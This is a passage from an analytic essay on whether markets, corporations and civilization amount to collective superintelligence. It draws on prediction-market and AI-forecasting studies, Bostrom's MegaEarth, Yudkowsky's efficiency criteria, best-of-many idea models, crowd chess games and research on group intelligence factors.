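Roll (1984), in *Orange Juice and Weather*, looked for this knowledge in the price of orange juice futures, which are contracts to deliver juice at a later date for a price agreed now. Orange juice was a good place to look because more than 98 per cent of American frozen orange juice came from the area around Orlando, so the weather there largely decided the size of the crop. If the price contained no information about the temperature beyond the official forecast, its movements would be unrelated to the forecast's later errors. The Economics Network, a site for economics teachers, quotes Roll's finding of a "statistically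 significant relation" between the two. Some traders evidently predicted the cold better than the National Weather Service, and their trades moved the price.

Temperature surprises, however, explained only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in price changes, and Roll conceded that there was "a large amount of inexplicable price volatility". Economists who doubt that markets are rational have often cited this result, because it is hard to see what would explain the price of orange juice if Florida's weather doesn't.

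Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2003), in *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?*, explain much of the puzzle. An unexpected fall from 80 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit does nothing to an orange crop, but a fall from 30 to 25 is devastating, so traders rightly ignore the temperature on most days. Only 4.5 per cent of winter days had freezing temperatures, but two-thirds of the winter's variation in price changes fell on those days, and a simple model of freezes accounts for about half of the variation. The price also jumps on the October day when the Department of Agriculture publishes its first forecast of the season's crop, and more than 40 per cent of the autumn variation falls on that one day. The economists who doubted the traders had fitted a straight line, which misses the distinction between harmless and harmful cold that the traders were already making.

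On Kalshi, an American exchange for betting on events, traders buy contracts on ranges for the next day's high temperature in a given city, such as 82–83°F, and the prices of all the ranges together give a forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, examined 7,590 daily markets across seven cities. An hour after trading opened, the market's forecast was typically off by 2.44 degrees, against 2.70 for the best public forecast, and this lead of about 10 per cent lasted into the following day. The lead was largest where cold fronts make forecasting difficult and disappeared in Miami, where the weather is easy to predict.

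Traders can use every public forecast when they bet, though. When Crosier combined the public forecasts, using the weights that had worked best on past days, the market's lead shrank to 3 or 4 per cent, less than a tenth of a degree. The gain is real, but small for such a large claim. Crosier also doesn't compare the price with the market's best trader. One person with a good private weather model and enough money could produce the same lead, in which case the price would reflect little beyond what that person knows.

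### Crowds, experts and machines

Temperature also suits bettors because they find out every day who was right. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), reports a study of about a million questions, on subjects from business to geopolitics, from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Events to which these platforms gave a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time, and forecasts at other probabilities were similarly accurate. A finer analysis found consistent over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

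Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, thinks a prediction market can create information. He calls calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen, a dumb standard. In most sports half the teams that play lose, so a market that gave every team a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but give no useful information. He prefers the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a forecaster does well only by being both bold and right. Calibration is too weak to settle the question here, since a calibrated price might contain nothing that a well-read trader didn't already know.

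*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites a harder test, a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasters' probabilities. A simple average can be hard to beat. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports contest in which it outperformed 99.7 per cent of the entrants.

Prices can be good even when many traders are biased, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by betting against it. Someone who tries to push a price away from the truth can even make it more accurate, by attracting informed traders who profit from correcting it. But this only works if informed traders take part. On Manifold, where people bet play money, trades placed at random could distort a price for weeks, especially on thinly traded questions. *Crowds Believe in You* also finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own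 goals.

The flu markets attracted few informed traders. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compares Polymarket's prices with a forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines from many research groups' models. Over 16 weekly flu markets in early 2026, the prices did worse than most of the individual models. On two of three measures, the best mix of the market's forecast and the official one gave the market no weight. For measles, the prices were less accurate than a simple statistical model that used only past case counts, which traders could have run in minutes. In the first flu market, traders put nearly 8 per cent of the probability on totals lower than the one already reported, although a running total can't fall.

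This is one platform over little more than a season, but the trading volumes suggest what went wrong. Average weekly trading in these markets was between $15,000 and $25,000, compared with about $3.7 billion for the 2024 presidential election. Crosier reasons that prices should beat public forecasts because traders can read those forecasts first, but the flu markets show that traders also need an incentive to do so.

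Single AI systems now compete with markets at forecasting. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did slightly worse than heavily traded markets, although a combination of the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the AI, beat both. By October 2026 the gap had closed. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests language models on 54 questions that also had Polymarket prices, and six of the models finished about level with the market, some slightly ahead and some slightly behind.

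Professional forecasters have also lost most of their lead over bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which is well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20. Four of the ten still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

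Hayek's argument relied on the relevant facts never coming together in one mind. For questions like these they often can, because much of what bears on an election or an interest rate decision is already in writing and a machine can read it. In the Polymarket comparison, every model did worse than the market when it couldn't look things up, and the models that gained most from looking things up read the most pages. Machines are less of a threat to Hayek's shipper, whose advantage comes from knowing which ships have half-empty holds this week, as long as nobody writes that information down.

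Pooling the machines didn't automatically help either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points a question behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. A crowd needs a way to give more weight to the members who know more, which the Kelly market does with money.

### What a price can't do

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if information is costly to gather, prices can't reveal everything traders have found out. If they did, anyone could read the price for free and do as well as the traders who had paid for research, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would have nothing to reveal, and someone could profit by starting. The market is stable only when prices reveal much of what researchers know but leave them enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

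Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a related result that a perfectly rational trader facing perfectly rational opponents should bet nothing, since the price is already at least as informative as any one person's opinion. Real people trade anyway, and the losses of those who overrate themselves help pay for the research.

It follows that in a working market somebody usually has information that the price doesn't reflect, because otherwise nobody could profit from gathering it. At best, then, market prices are more accurate than any one participant across a wide range of questions, while on each question some expert is more accurate than the price. The argument also helps explain the flu markets, where an epidemiologist could hardly earn back the cost of a good model by trading in a market with a volume of $20,000 a week.

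Computer scientists have raised a different difficulty, that a market may be unable to quickly reach the prices that balance supply and demand. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, under certain conditions, some set of prices does this for every good at once, but their proof gives no quick way to find it. Xi Chen and colleagues showed in 2009 that finding such prices is PPAD-complete even when each person's satisfaction is the sum of what he or she gets from each good separately. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that includes finding an equilibrium of a game, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists doubt that anyone will find a fast general method for these hardest problems. If no computer can find the prices quickly, a market presumably can't either, since a computer could in principle simulate the market.

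The hardness results weaken the picture of the market as a giant computer more than they weaken Hayek's view. He thought that adjustments were probably never perfect and claimed only that people "move in the right direction". The results concern worst cases, and real economies may be easier. They would also apply to a superintelligent machine, so they are not evidence that a machine would find the prices where a market fails to.

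A more serious limitation is that prices can rank options but can't generate new ones. Someone at Kalshi decides which temperature ranges to offer, and someone at Polymarket writes the questions. A trader who thinks a question is stupid can only decline to bet. Arbital's thorium reactor example illustrates the same limitation, since a hundred million dollars of trading would not produce a design.

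Admirers of markets can rightly reply that "the market" includes the inventors and firms who hope to profit, as well as prices, so a rise in the price of tin does lead to new alloys. This is probably the best thing about markets. But the thinking happens in a metallurgist's head or a firm's laboratory, and the price only indicates that a new alloy would be profitable. Competition then selects the better alloys, much as evolution selects among mutations, except that people rather than chance supply the variety. Even this larger market can't come up with anything its members couldn't, though it can be much better than any of them at finding out which of their ideas work.

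### Summaries or minds

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues accept Hayek's account of prices but don't think it makes markets anything like minds. They see markets, bureaucracies and elections as technologies that summarize what very large numbers of people know and want, and they group them with earlier inventions such as writing and print. The summaries leave out information that nobody can recover from them. Prices may omit the harm from carbon emissions unless a government taxes them. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability was building up. They think people take markets and states for agents partly because stories, which have characters, are such a good way of passing on information.

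Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare a price to the signals of submission that macaques give one another. The signals give the troop a rough consensus about which monkey would beat which, so no monkey has to remember every fight. By this comparison, calling a market a superintelligence is like saying that the troop's ranking can think.

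Hayek might not have objected. He called the price system "a kind of machinery for registering change" and compared it to a telecommunications system and to the dials an engineer watches, but he never called it a mind in that essay. On this reading, he agrees with Farrell and colleagues and disagrees with some of his admirers.

Their argument is uneven, though. Lossiness by itself proves little, because the Knight essay also points out that no organism can take in its surroundings in full, so every mind relies on summaries too. Their claim that large language models are only another summarizing technology has quickly become less convincing, since De Neufville now describes AI forecasters as reasoning through a question like a skilled person, which no price does. Their claim about markets doesn't depend on the one about language models, and a better argument supports it. New ideas come from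 people, who notice things, form theories, revise them and set themselves new goals, while markets only pass around and organize the results.

The example of the three gamblers supports most of this. The price can change without any trader changing their mind, as it did when it went from 0.533 to 0.6125. But the price can only reweight the opinions traders already hold. If the true probability of the event is 0.95, money will flow to the trader who believes 0.8, and the price will gradually rise towards 0.8 and stay there until someone joins with a more accurate estimate.

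## The case that existing collectives fall short of superintelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both accept that firms and markets do things no single person could. Bostrom does not call them superintelligences because he sets the bar far above anything people have organized so far. Yudkowsky thinks firms fall short because they make mistakes that outsiders can see.

### Bostrom's threshold

Bostrom requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, and by "current" he means the early twenty-first century. Today's firms, governments and scientific communities are among those systems and cannot outperform themselves, so none of them can qualify.

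Bostrom thinks a society would have to change enormously to become a superintelligence. He thinks a better format for academic conferences would not be enough, nor would an algorithm that better predicted which books and films people will like, a 50 per cent rise in the world's population, or a way of teaching that fits a six-hour school day into four hours.

To show what would count as superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, which has today's communication and coordination technology but a million times as many people. Earth had about seven billion people when he wrote. If a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein arises at least once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once, and far more who were only slightly less gifted. He expects new ideas and technologies would appear there very quickly, and he counts MegaEarth's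 civilization as a collective superintelligence, though a loosely integrated one whose members still think separately.

Bostrom holds that half as many people again is too few and a million times as many is enough, but he doesn't say where between the two the line falls. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure, so "vastly" can't be quantified.

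Bostrom accepts that population growth alone, at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene epoch ended about 12,000 years ago, means humanity is approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. He adds that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may also have given humanity boosts, singly or together, so large that another of the same size would produce a collective superintelligence. This concedes a lot to people who say that civilization already is one. On his account they are nearly right by the standards of most of human history, and wrong now only because he measures from the present.

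Nothing in Bostrom's definition implies that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser, where wisdom means getting "the important things approximately right". By his definition, a society that pollutes its rivers and wipes out species could still be highly intelligent, though some readers will feel that it can't be. He imagines an organization that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but fails to guard against risks to its own existence, grows explosively for a short time and then collapses. If it were capable enough, it would still have been a superintelligence. Wars and bad policies therefore don't refute the claim that civilization is a superintelligence, and the claim alone is no reason for reassurance.

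### Seven hundred thousand Newtons

Phil Goetz argued in the *Superintelligence 5* reading group that the geniuses of Bostrom's MegaEarth would achieve far less than Bostrom supposes. Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and Athens produced Aristotle when it had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals in the fourth century BC. Using four lists of significant advances, Goetz calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientific journals, and probably of scientists, grew by about the same factor, so the total number of recognized advances hardly changed.

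Goetz blames a shortage of attention. Researchers can read only so many papers, and they mostly read the ones others already cite, so as a field grows, the number of researchers whose work is widely read grows much more slowly. If he is right, researchers on MegaEarth, which has our journals and conferences, would notice hardly more breakthroughs than we do.

Another participant replied that we remember Newton's Europe and Aristotle's Athens because they had Newton and Aristotle, so they are a poor guide to how often such people appear. Others thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had seen the easy discoveries in that field run out within a few years. In the first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, physicists laid a sheet on a support, attached wires and took measurements at low temperature. By about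 2012, the clearest route to a publishable paper was to stack two sheets of graphene with boron nitride between them, without letting the layers short-circuit, then attach wires at exact points and destroy the support underneath, all while keeping every surface clean. This researcher also doubted that science would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, although Goetz's figures seem to imply that it would.

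The two explanations lead to different forecasts for MegaEarth. If the easy discoveries run out, a planet with a million times as many scientists still gets much further than we have, though each advance takes more work than the last. If attention is the limit, the planet gets much further only if it also finds a better way to organize its science. Counts of discoveries can't show which explanation is right, because both imply that output per scientist will fall. Goetz's counts are also weak evidence because people who compile lists of great advances tend to choose the highlights of each period, and the number of highlights may stay about the same however much work was done. But on either explanation, extra people bring steeply diminishing returns, so requiring a million times the population is less extravagant than it sounds.

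### A threshold that moves

Another participant in the group found the threshold confusing. Superintelligence usually means greatly outperforming a human, but for a collective it seems to mean greatly outperforming today's collectives, which have been improving for a long time. A word that refers to different levels of ability in different kinds of entity isn't much use in an argument. If we expect something special to happen when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence, then at first sight we should expect something similar when an organization reaches it.

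The reply granted that humanity is clearly superintelligent compared with one person, but added that this fact interests Bostrom little. On this reading, he is interested in the possibility that people will build something outside humanity that can vastly outperform the whole species at arbitrary tasks, and that no rival could then challenge. Wal-Mart and South Korea have more "generality and optimization power" than any living human, but neither is likely to outpace its rivals permanently. It then makes sense for the threshold for superintelligence to change with the abilities of the time, because a machine built in 2100 that would have astonished people in 2014 is no great danger to its contemporaries if it seems stupid to them.

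This probably explains Bostrom's choice correctly, but it changes the subject from intelligence to power, and having one doesn't guarantee having the other. The participant who wrote the reply later conceded that an organization could come to dominate the world by discovering a single technology and keeping it to itself, without becoming more intelligent in general. Conversely, a hundred equally brilliant machines with different owners might hold one another in check, so that none was invincible, but each would still be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Someone who says that civilization is a superintelligence can therefore accept the whole reply if they give up the idea that the word alone is enough to judge how much danger we are in.

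The objector also replied that the usual arguments for accelerating self-improvement in intelligent machines don't depend on the machines being software, so they seem to apply equally well to organizations, which nobody expects to improve this way. The objector didn't think the relevant difference would be hard to find, but wanted people who use these arguments to say what it is.

Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty, since the human standard rises as better tools and textbooks let people do more. They therefore limit the experts in their comparison to the technology of 2010. This keeps the threshold fixed but makes it somewhat arbitrary.

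### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky's argument that corporations are not superintelligences begins with a warning about the continuum fallacy, the mistake of concluding that two things don't really differ because no sharp line divides them. Because intelligence comes in degrees, it is easy to slide from "a firm can do more than a person" to "a firm is a superintelligence". To avoid this, he checks corporations against each of the properties he expects to matter in advanced AI.

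| Property | Whether corporations have it, according to Arbital |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about goals in many different fields | Yes, because their staff can |
| Understanding the wider world, and modelling and deceiving people | Yes, because their staff can |
| Superhuman results on work that splits among many people | Yes |
| Superhuman results on other work | No; they range from below human level to that of a very able person |
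| Strategies that outsiders couldn't have foreseen | Not in general, unless their researchers know something secret about a field |
| Epistemic efficiency | No, except perhaps in limited fields at the very few firms with busy, well-subsidized internal prediction markets |
| Instrumental efficiency | No |
| Thinking faster than a person, or redesigning how they think | No, or hardly at all |

Most of the points in corporations' favour come from the people inside them. Yudkowsky thinks that calling a corporation a superintelligence because of these points commits the noncentral fallacy, which means treating an atypical member of a category as if it were typical. He puts most weight on epistemic and instrumental efficiency.

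An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, for example, but we shouldn't expect it to overestimate the number by ten per cent. Any reasoning that led us to expect this would also be available to the superintelligence, which would already have corrected its estimate.

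Over short periods, the share prices of large companies come close to having no predictable errors, even though they sometimes fall sharply and so must sometimes have been wrong. Polymarket's flu markets did worse. Traders bet on totals that could no longer occur, and anyone who noticed could have predicted which way the prices were wrong. A company's own estimates are usually more like the flu markets than the stock exchange. If an aircraft maker's new models always arrive late, and its critics always say beforehand that they will, its schedules have a predictable bias.

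Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the observer can think of. Arbital gives the example of an ordinary player facing a strong chess program. If the program makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks or that the move they expected has a hidden flaw, not that the program likes moving pawns. Yudkowsky didn't think the programs of the time met this standard relative to a grandmaster with hours to think, but chess programs have become much stronger since.

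When a firm does something that looks stupid, it may simply have made a mistake. Yudkowsky's evidence is that share prices often rise after a chief executive is dismissed.

A company's share price can reflect a mistake that the company fails to correct. Suppose traders think a company is worth $100 a share under its present chief executive and $110 under a better one, and see a one in ten chance that the board will make the change. The shares will trade at about $101, and jump to $110 if the board dismisses the chief executive. The $101 price is a sensible estimate, and a trader can't profit from knowing how bad the chief executive is because the price already reflects it. Only the board can correct the mistake, and it either hasn't noticed or doesn't care to.

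Arbital gives no figures for how often this happens, and a rise in the share price shows only that traders expect an improvement. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that outsiders be right often enough that we can't dismiss them out of hand, and nobody dismisses them. Business history is full of accounts of obvious blunders, and economists are less suspicious of these than of claims to have found a large, predictable error in share prices.

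A firm can survive competition despite making many mistakes, as long as its rivals make more. Yudkowsky adds that standard economic theory doesn't predict that any firm will be instrumentally efficient. If firms were, he argues, anyone could get the best reactor design that people can imagine by offering a firm a well-written contract. The contract would make the firm want the best design, and an efficient firm would always pursue its goals at least as well as any human adviser could suggest. In practice, people who commission reactors don't expect this.

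### How demanding efficiency is

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats hospitals, accounting firms and other organized groups as evidence about what superhuman intelligence might be like, but warns that they may not represent the range of possible superintelligences. A reader objected, citing Yudkowsky's efficiency argument, and the reply was that instrumental efficiency is relative. A corporation may be inefficient compared with a market, which draws on many more people, but efficient compared with whoever tried to control it. If a legislature or founder ever wrote rules for an institution that later consistently outwitted its creators, we could learn from how well the rules worked.

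Yudkowsky's definition already names an observer, so he could agree with most of this. But his argument that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient works only if the observer is all of humanity. This is an especially harsh comparison for a corporation, because humanity includes its staff. Boeing could pass only if no employee, competitor or retired engineer could ever see a better move than the one it made. It does much better against a weaker observer. Few airline passengers could suggest any improvement to the wing, so in wing design Boeing is probably efficient relative to them, much as the chess program is relative to the ordinary player.

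Yudkowsky writes that an agent which is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, is "almost surely superintelligent". This makes efficiency good evidence of superintelligence, but to conclude that anything without it falls short, he would also need to show that every superintelligence is efficient.

One of Arbital's readers tried to prove that a superintelligence can't make errors that people can predict. Suppose it made one. A superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors, so it can predict this one too. It wouldn't knowingly leave an error uncorrected, so the error can't exist. But being better at a task overall doesn't mean being better on every occasion, so the superintelligence might not predict this error. Doctors are better at diagnosis than their patients, though a patient occasionally notices something the doctor has missed. A system could meet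 Bostrom's general definition, which requires only that it far exceed people in virtually all domains, and still occasionally make a mistake that a person could catch.

The Arbital commenter who preferred to picture advanced AI as an "idealized corporation" objected more broadly that efficiency is sufficient for many of the things people find interesting or alarming about superintelligence, but necessary for almost none of them. An AI could transform the economy, or be very hard to make safe, well before it was smarter than people in every way, and the commenter saw no sudden change in either respect at that point. The commenter suggested starting from a much weaker assumption, such as efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

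The reply defending the entry gave efficiency a more modest role. It described efficiency as something we should expect from any system with enough cognitive power, and as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something foolish when a human could think of a better plan. It also said that efficiency separates the most important superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people want to treat as equally worrying. It conceded that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

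Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a similar standard, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance, or roughly when no human has anything useful to suggest. They thought this might be far more demanding than their own definition, which already excludes every existing corporation. They also accept that a system that only matched human experts, across a broad enough range of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

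So efficiency is best understood as a mark of the strongest kind of superintelligence. Firms lack it, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer from life among corporations what opposing such a system would be like, since people regularly notice and exploit companies' mistakes. But a firm could lack efficiency and still be superintelligent by a looser standard. A more damaging point in Yudkowsky's list is that corporations do no better than a very able person on work that can't be split among many people. If this is true, they fail even Bostrom's general definition, which requires superhuman performance in virtually all domains.

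## Whether a group can think better than its best member

Yudkowsky argues that firms do no better than a very able person on work that can't be divided. In his Arbital entry on corporations, he imagines a firm the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, when computers still played it badly. The firm could have its strongest player compete, but he doubts that its other employees would add much, so it would lose to the world champion. By contrast, Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone.

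Both tasks take a lot of thought, and both firms employ tens of thousands of capable people. The tasks differ in how people can combine their efforts.

The simplest way to combine people is to split the work among them, which increases how much they can do. AI Impacts points out that ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but the patients don't get better therapy.

Specialization widens the range of things a group can do well. Miles draws the abilities of an engine designer, an aerodynamicist and other rocket engineers as narrow peaks, and the ability of the whole firm as a line over the tops of them. The line can cover as many fields as the firm can afford specialists for, but in each field it is never higher than the best specialist.

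An airliner draws on the knowledge of all its specialists, so it can be far beyond what any one of them could make. This works because the engineers have agreed how the parts connect. The wing team needs to know the engine's weight, thrust and mounting points, but not how its turbine blades stay cool. Go is harder to divide, because the value of a stone in one corner often depends on stones elsewhere. Thorndike found a similar contrast in a 1938 experiment listed by AI Impacts. Groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because solvers can each fill in the words they know, while someone making a crossword has to fit every word to its neighbours.

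The remaining way to combine people is to ask everyone for an idea and keep the best. This matters most to whether a group can out-think its members, because it can raise height, the quality of a single idea.

### The best of a thousand ideas

In a simple model by Miles, each person has one idea and the group always picks the best one. The ideas' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. In his video, he gives the group's average score as about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Recalculating with a standard deviation of 20 gives higher scores. His figures would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12.

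If one person's idea falls short of some score with probability *p*, then *N* independent ideas all fall short with probability *p*ᴺ, and at least one reaches it with probability 1 − *p*ᴺ. A score of 160 is three standard deviations above the mean, and one person reaches it about once in 740 attempts. A thousand people trying independently have a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them reaches it. On average, the best of a thousand ideas scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 165.

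| People | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Half-shared ideas, perfect judge | Half-shared ideas, fallible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |
| 1 million | 197 | 169 | 140 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 | 152 |

The first column of scores supports Miles's conclusion that adding people brings diminishing returns. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. He is also right that the thousand are clearly superhuman at this task. In 95% of their attempts, their best idea scores above about 155, which one person beats only three times in a thousand attempts.

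Miles warns that the model overstates how well groups do, because people's ideas are not independent. Colleagues have read the same textbooks and make the same mistakes. In the next column, the correlation between people's scores is 0.5, so the whole group shares half of the variance. Adding people improves only the other half, which has a standard deviation of about 14, so a thousand people reach only 146. Fewer than sixty people with independent scores would do as well.

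*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews experiments in which groups tend to do better when their members know different things and think in different ways, and worse when their members' judgments are highly correlated. Letting people talk before they answer can help because they share information, but it can also hurt because they stop thinking independently. A manager who opens a meeting with their own opinion is probably making the group's judgments more correlated.

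The results also depend on the bell curve, which makes extreme scores very rare. If the quality of ideas had a heavier upper tail, as the number of citations to scientific papers does, the best idea in a large group would be much further ahead. Suppose the chance that an idea is at least *x* times as good as a basic one is 1 in *x*². A group a hundred times as large would then have a best idea about ten times as good. Nobody knows which curve fits business strategies or theories of gravity, so the table shows how the returns can diminish but not how fast they do in practice.

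### Knowing a good idea when you see one

The model also assumes that the group can tell which idea is best. The last column of the table drops this assumption by adding a random error to the judge's impression of each idea. The error has a standard deviation of 20, the same as for the ideas themselves. A thousand people with half-shared ideas then settle on one worth about 126, which seven independent people with a perfect judge would match. Under the same conditions, all eight billion people on Earth would do about as well as a hundred independent people with a perfect judge.

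Real judges can do worse than this, because their mistakes aren't random. A group is most likely to misjudge ideas far above its usual level. Miles's example is the 37th move of the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. A professional commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pretty much the winning move. AlphaGo had put the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. By that estimate, a firm with a hundred thousand good players might well have a few who would suggest the move, but the people choosing between suggestions would almost certainly reject it.

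This limit matters little when checking an answer is much easier than inventing one. Anyone can see that a crossword answer fits or that a rocket that exploded has failed. But Miles notes that an explosion is an expensive way to find out, and that spotting the fault in the blueprints takes nearly the same skill as designing a rocket that works. So we should expect the best-of-many method to improve the quality of a group's ideas most where answers are easy to check, and to stall near the judges' own level where answers are hard to check.

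### Chess against a crowd

The best-known test of a crowd's judgement is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, and a World Team open to anyone on the internet. Microsoft hosted the game. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move for the World Team, the public voted, and the most popular move was played. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky and Miles cite the result as evidence that a crowd can't play far above its best individuals.

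The World team that played Kasparov was smaller than its name suggests. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about 5,000 people voted, and that 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts.

The World's best idea came from one person, a 15-year-old coach named Irina Krush. She relates in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that she found a new tenth move while looking at positions on a pocket chess set, and showed it to her grandmaster trainers before proposing it. The move won the vote, and Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". The voters followed her recommendations every time until the fiftieth move.

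But Krush had help. She gathered the bulletin board's analysis, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. As she considered her sixteenth move, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman e-mailed to correct her evaluation of one line, which led her to a better move. Khalifman won a version of the world championship while the game was still going on. People were correcting one another's ideas before the vote, which goes beyond choosing the best of many ideas.

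The ending shows how the process could fail. Analysts later concluded that the World lost its chance of a draw on the 54th move, when voters preferred Krush's recommendation to the saving move recommended by another coach, Étienne Bacrot. Four moves later, an e-mail fault delayed Krush's recommendation, and the vote went to a move that members of the bulletin board already knew would lose quickly. Voting was also insecure, as one member showed by casting 5 per cent of all the votes for a queen sacrifice by himself.

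Kasparov's win is weaker evidence against crowds than their critics suggest. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, and he later admitted that he had been reading the World Team's discussions. The team, whose coaches were teenagers, kept the world's strongest player from reaching a winning position for 53 moves, so it played well above its coaches' level. It is impossible to know from one game whether it played better than Khalifman would have alone with as much time. Both sides also used computers, although the chess programs of 1999 handled the ending badly.

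Later crowds have had mixed results. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, drew with a crowd of 143,000 at freestyle chess, which shuffles the back row of pieces so that players can't rely on memorized openings (Michigan Public, 2025).

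TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the second crowd nearly lost at the start. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. After that the crowd settled down. Carlsen praised its "very, very sound chess", though he thought it had perhaps not chosen the most enterprising moves. We might expect this from voting, which removes most blunders but also brilliant moves that few people understand.

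Magnus Carlsen's 2025 draw with an online crowd of 143,000 people is less impressive given that he had also drawn with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Chess programs now play far better than any human, so the 2025 result is evidence about human thinking only if very few of the 143,000 consulted one. Neither game shows a crowd playing clearly better than the best individual.

### Measuring a group's intelligence

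People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical quantity called the general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor in groups. They gave small groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiating and making moral judgements, and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

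A single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores in the first study, which had 40 groups, and 44 per cent in the second, which had 152. The researchers then gave each group a new task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a later study of pairs, reports that the group factor had a correlation of 0.52 with success at checkers against a computer and 0.28 with success at an architectural design task. The factor therefore explained only about 27 and 8 per cent of the variation in performance. The average intelligence of the members was only weakly related to the group factor. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took roughly equal turns to speak.

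Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six samples from four such studies in 2017 and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt to reproduce the factor by researchers unconnected with Woolley had partly or completely failed, while every attempt by her team and its collaborators had succeeded. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. Across 857 groups, they did find a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, but the uncertainty was wide, from 0.10 to 0.40.

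Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable verdict in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the collective intelligence factor. How a group worked together predicted it best, followed by the members' skill. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't resolve the concern about independent replication.

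Individual ability may also matter more than the original studies suggested. Rowe and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between members' average IQ and group performance, but their estimate came from only 366 groups, and they cite three earlier meta-analyses in which it was 0.28. *High-performing teams*, a 2024 study, mentions experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

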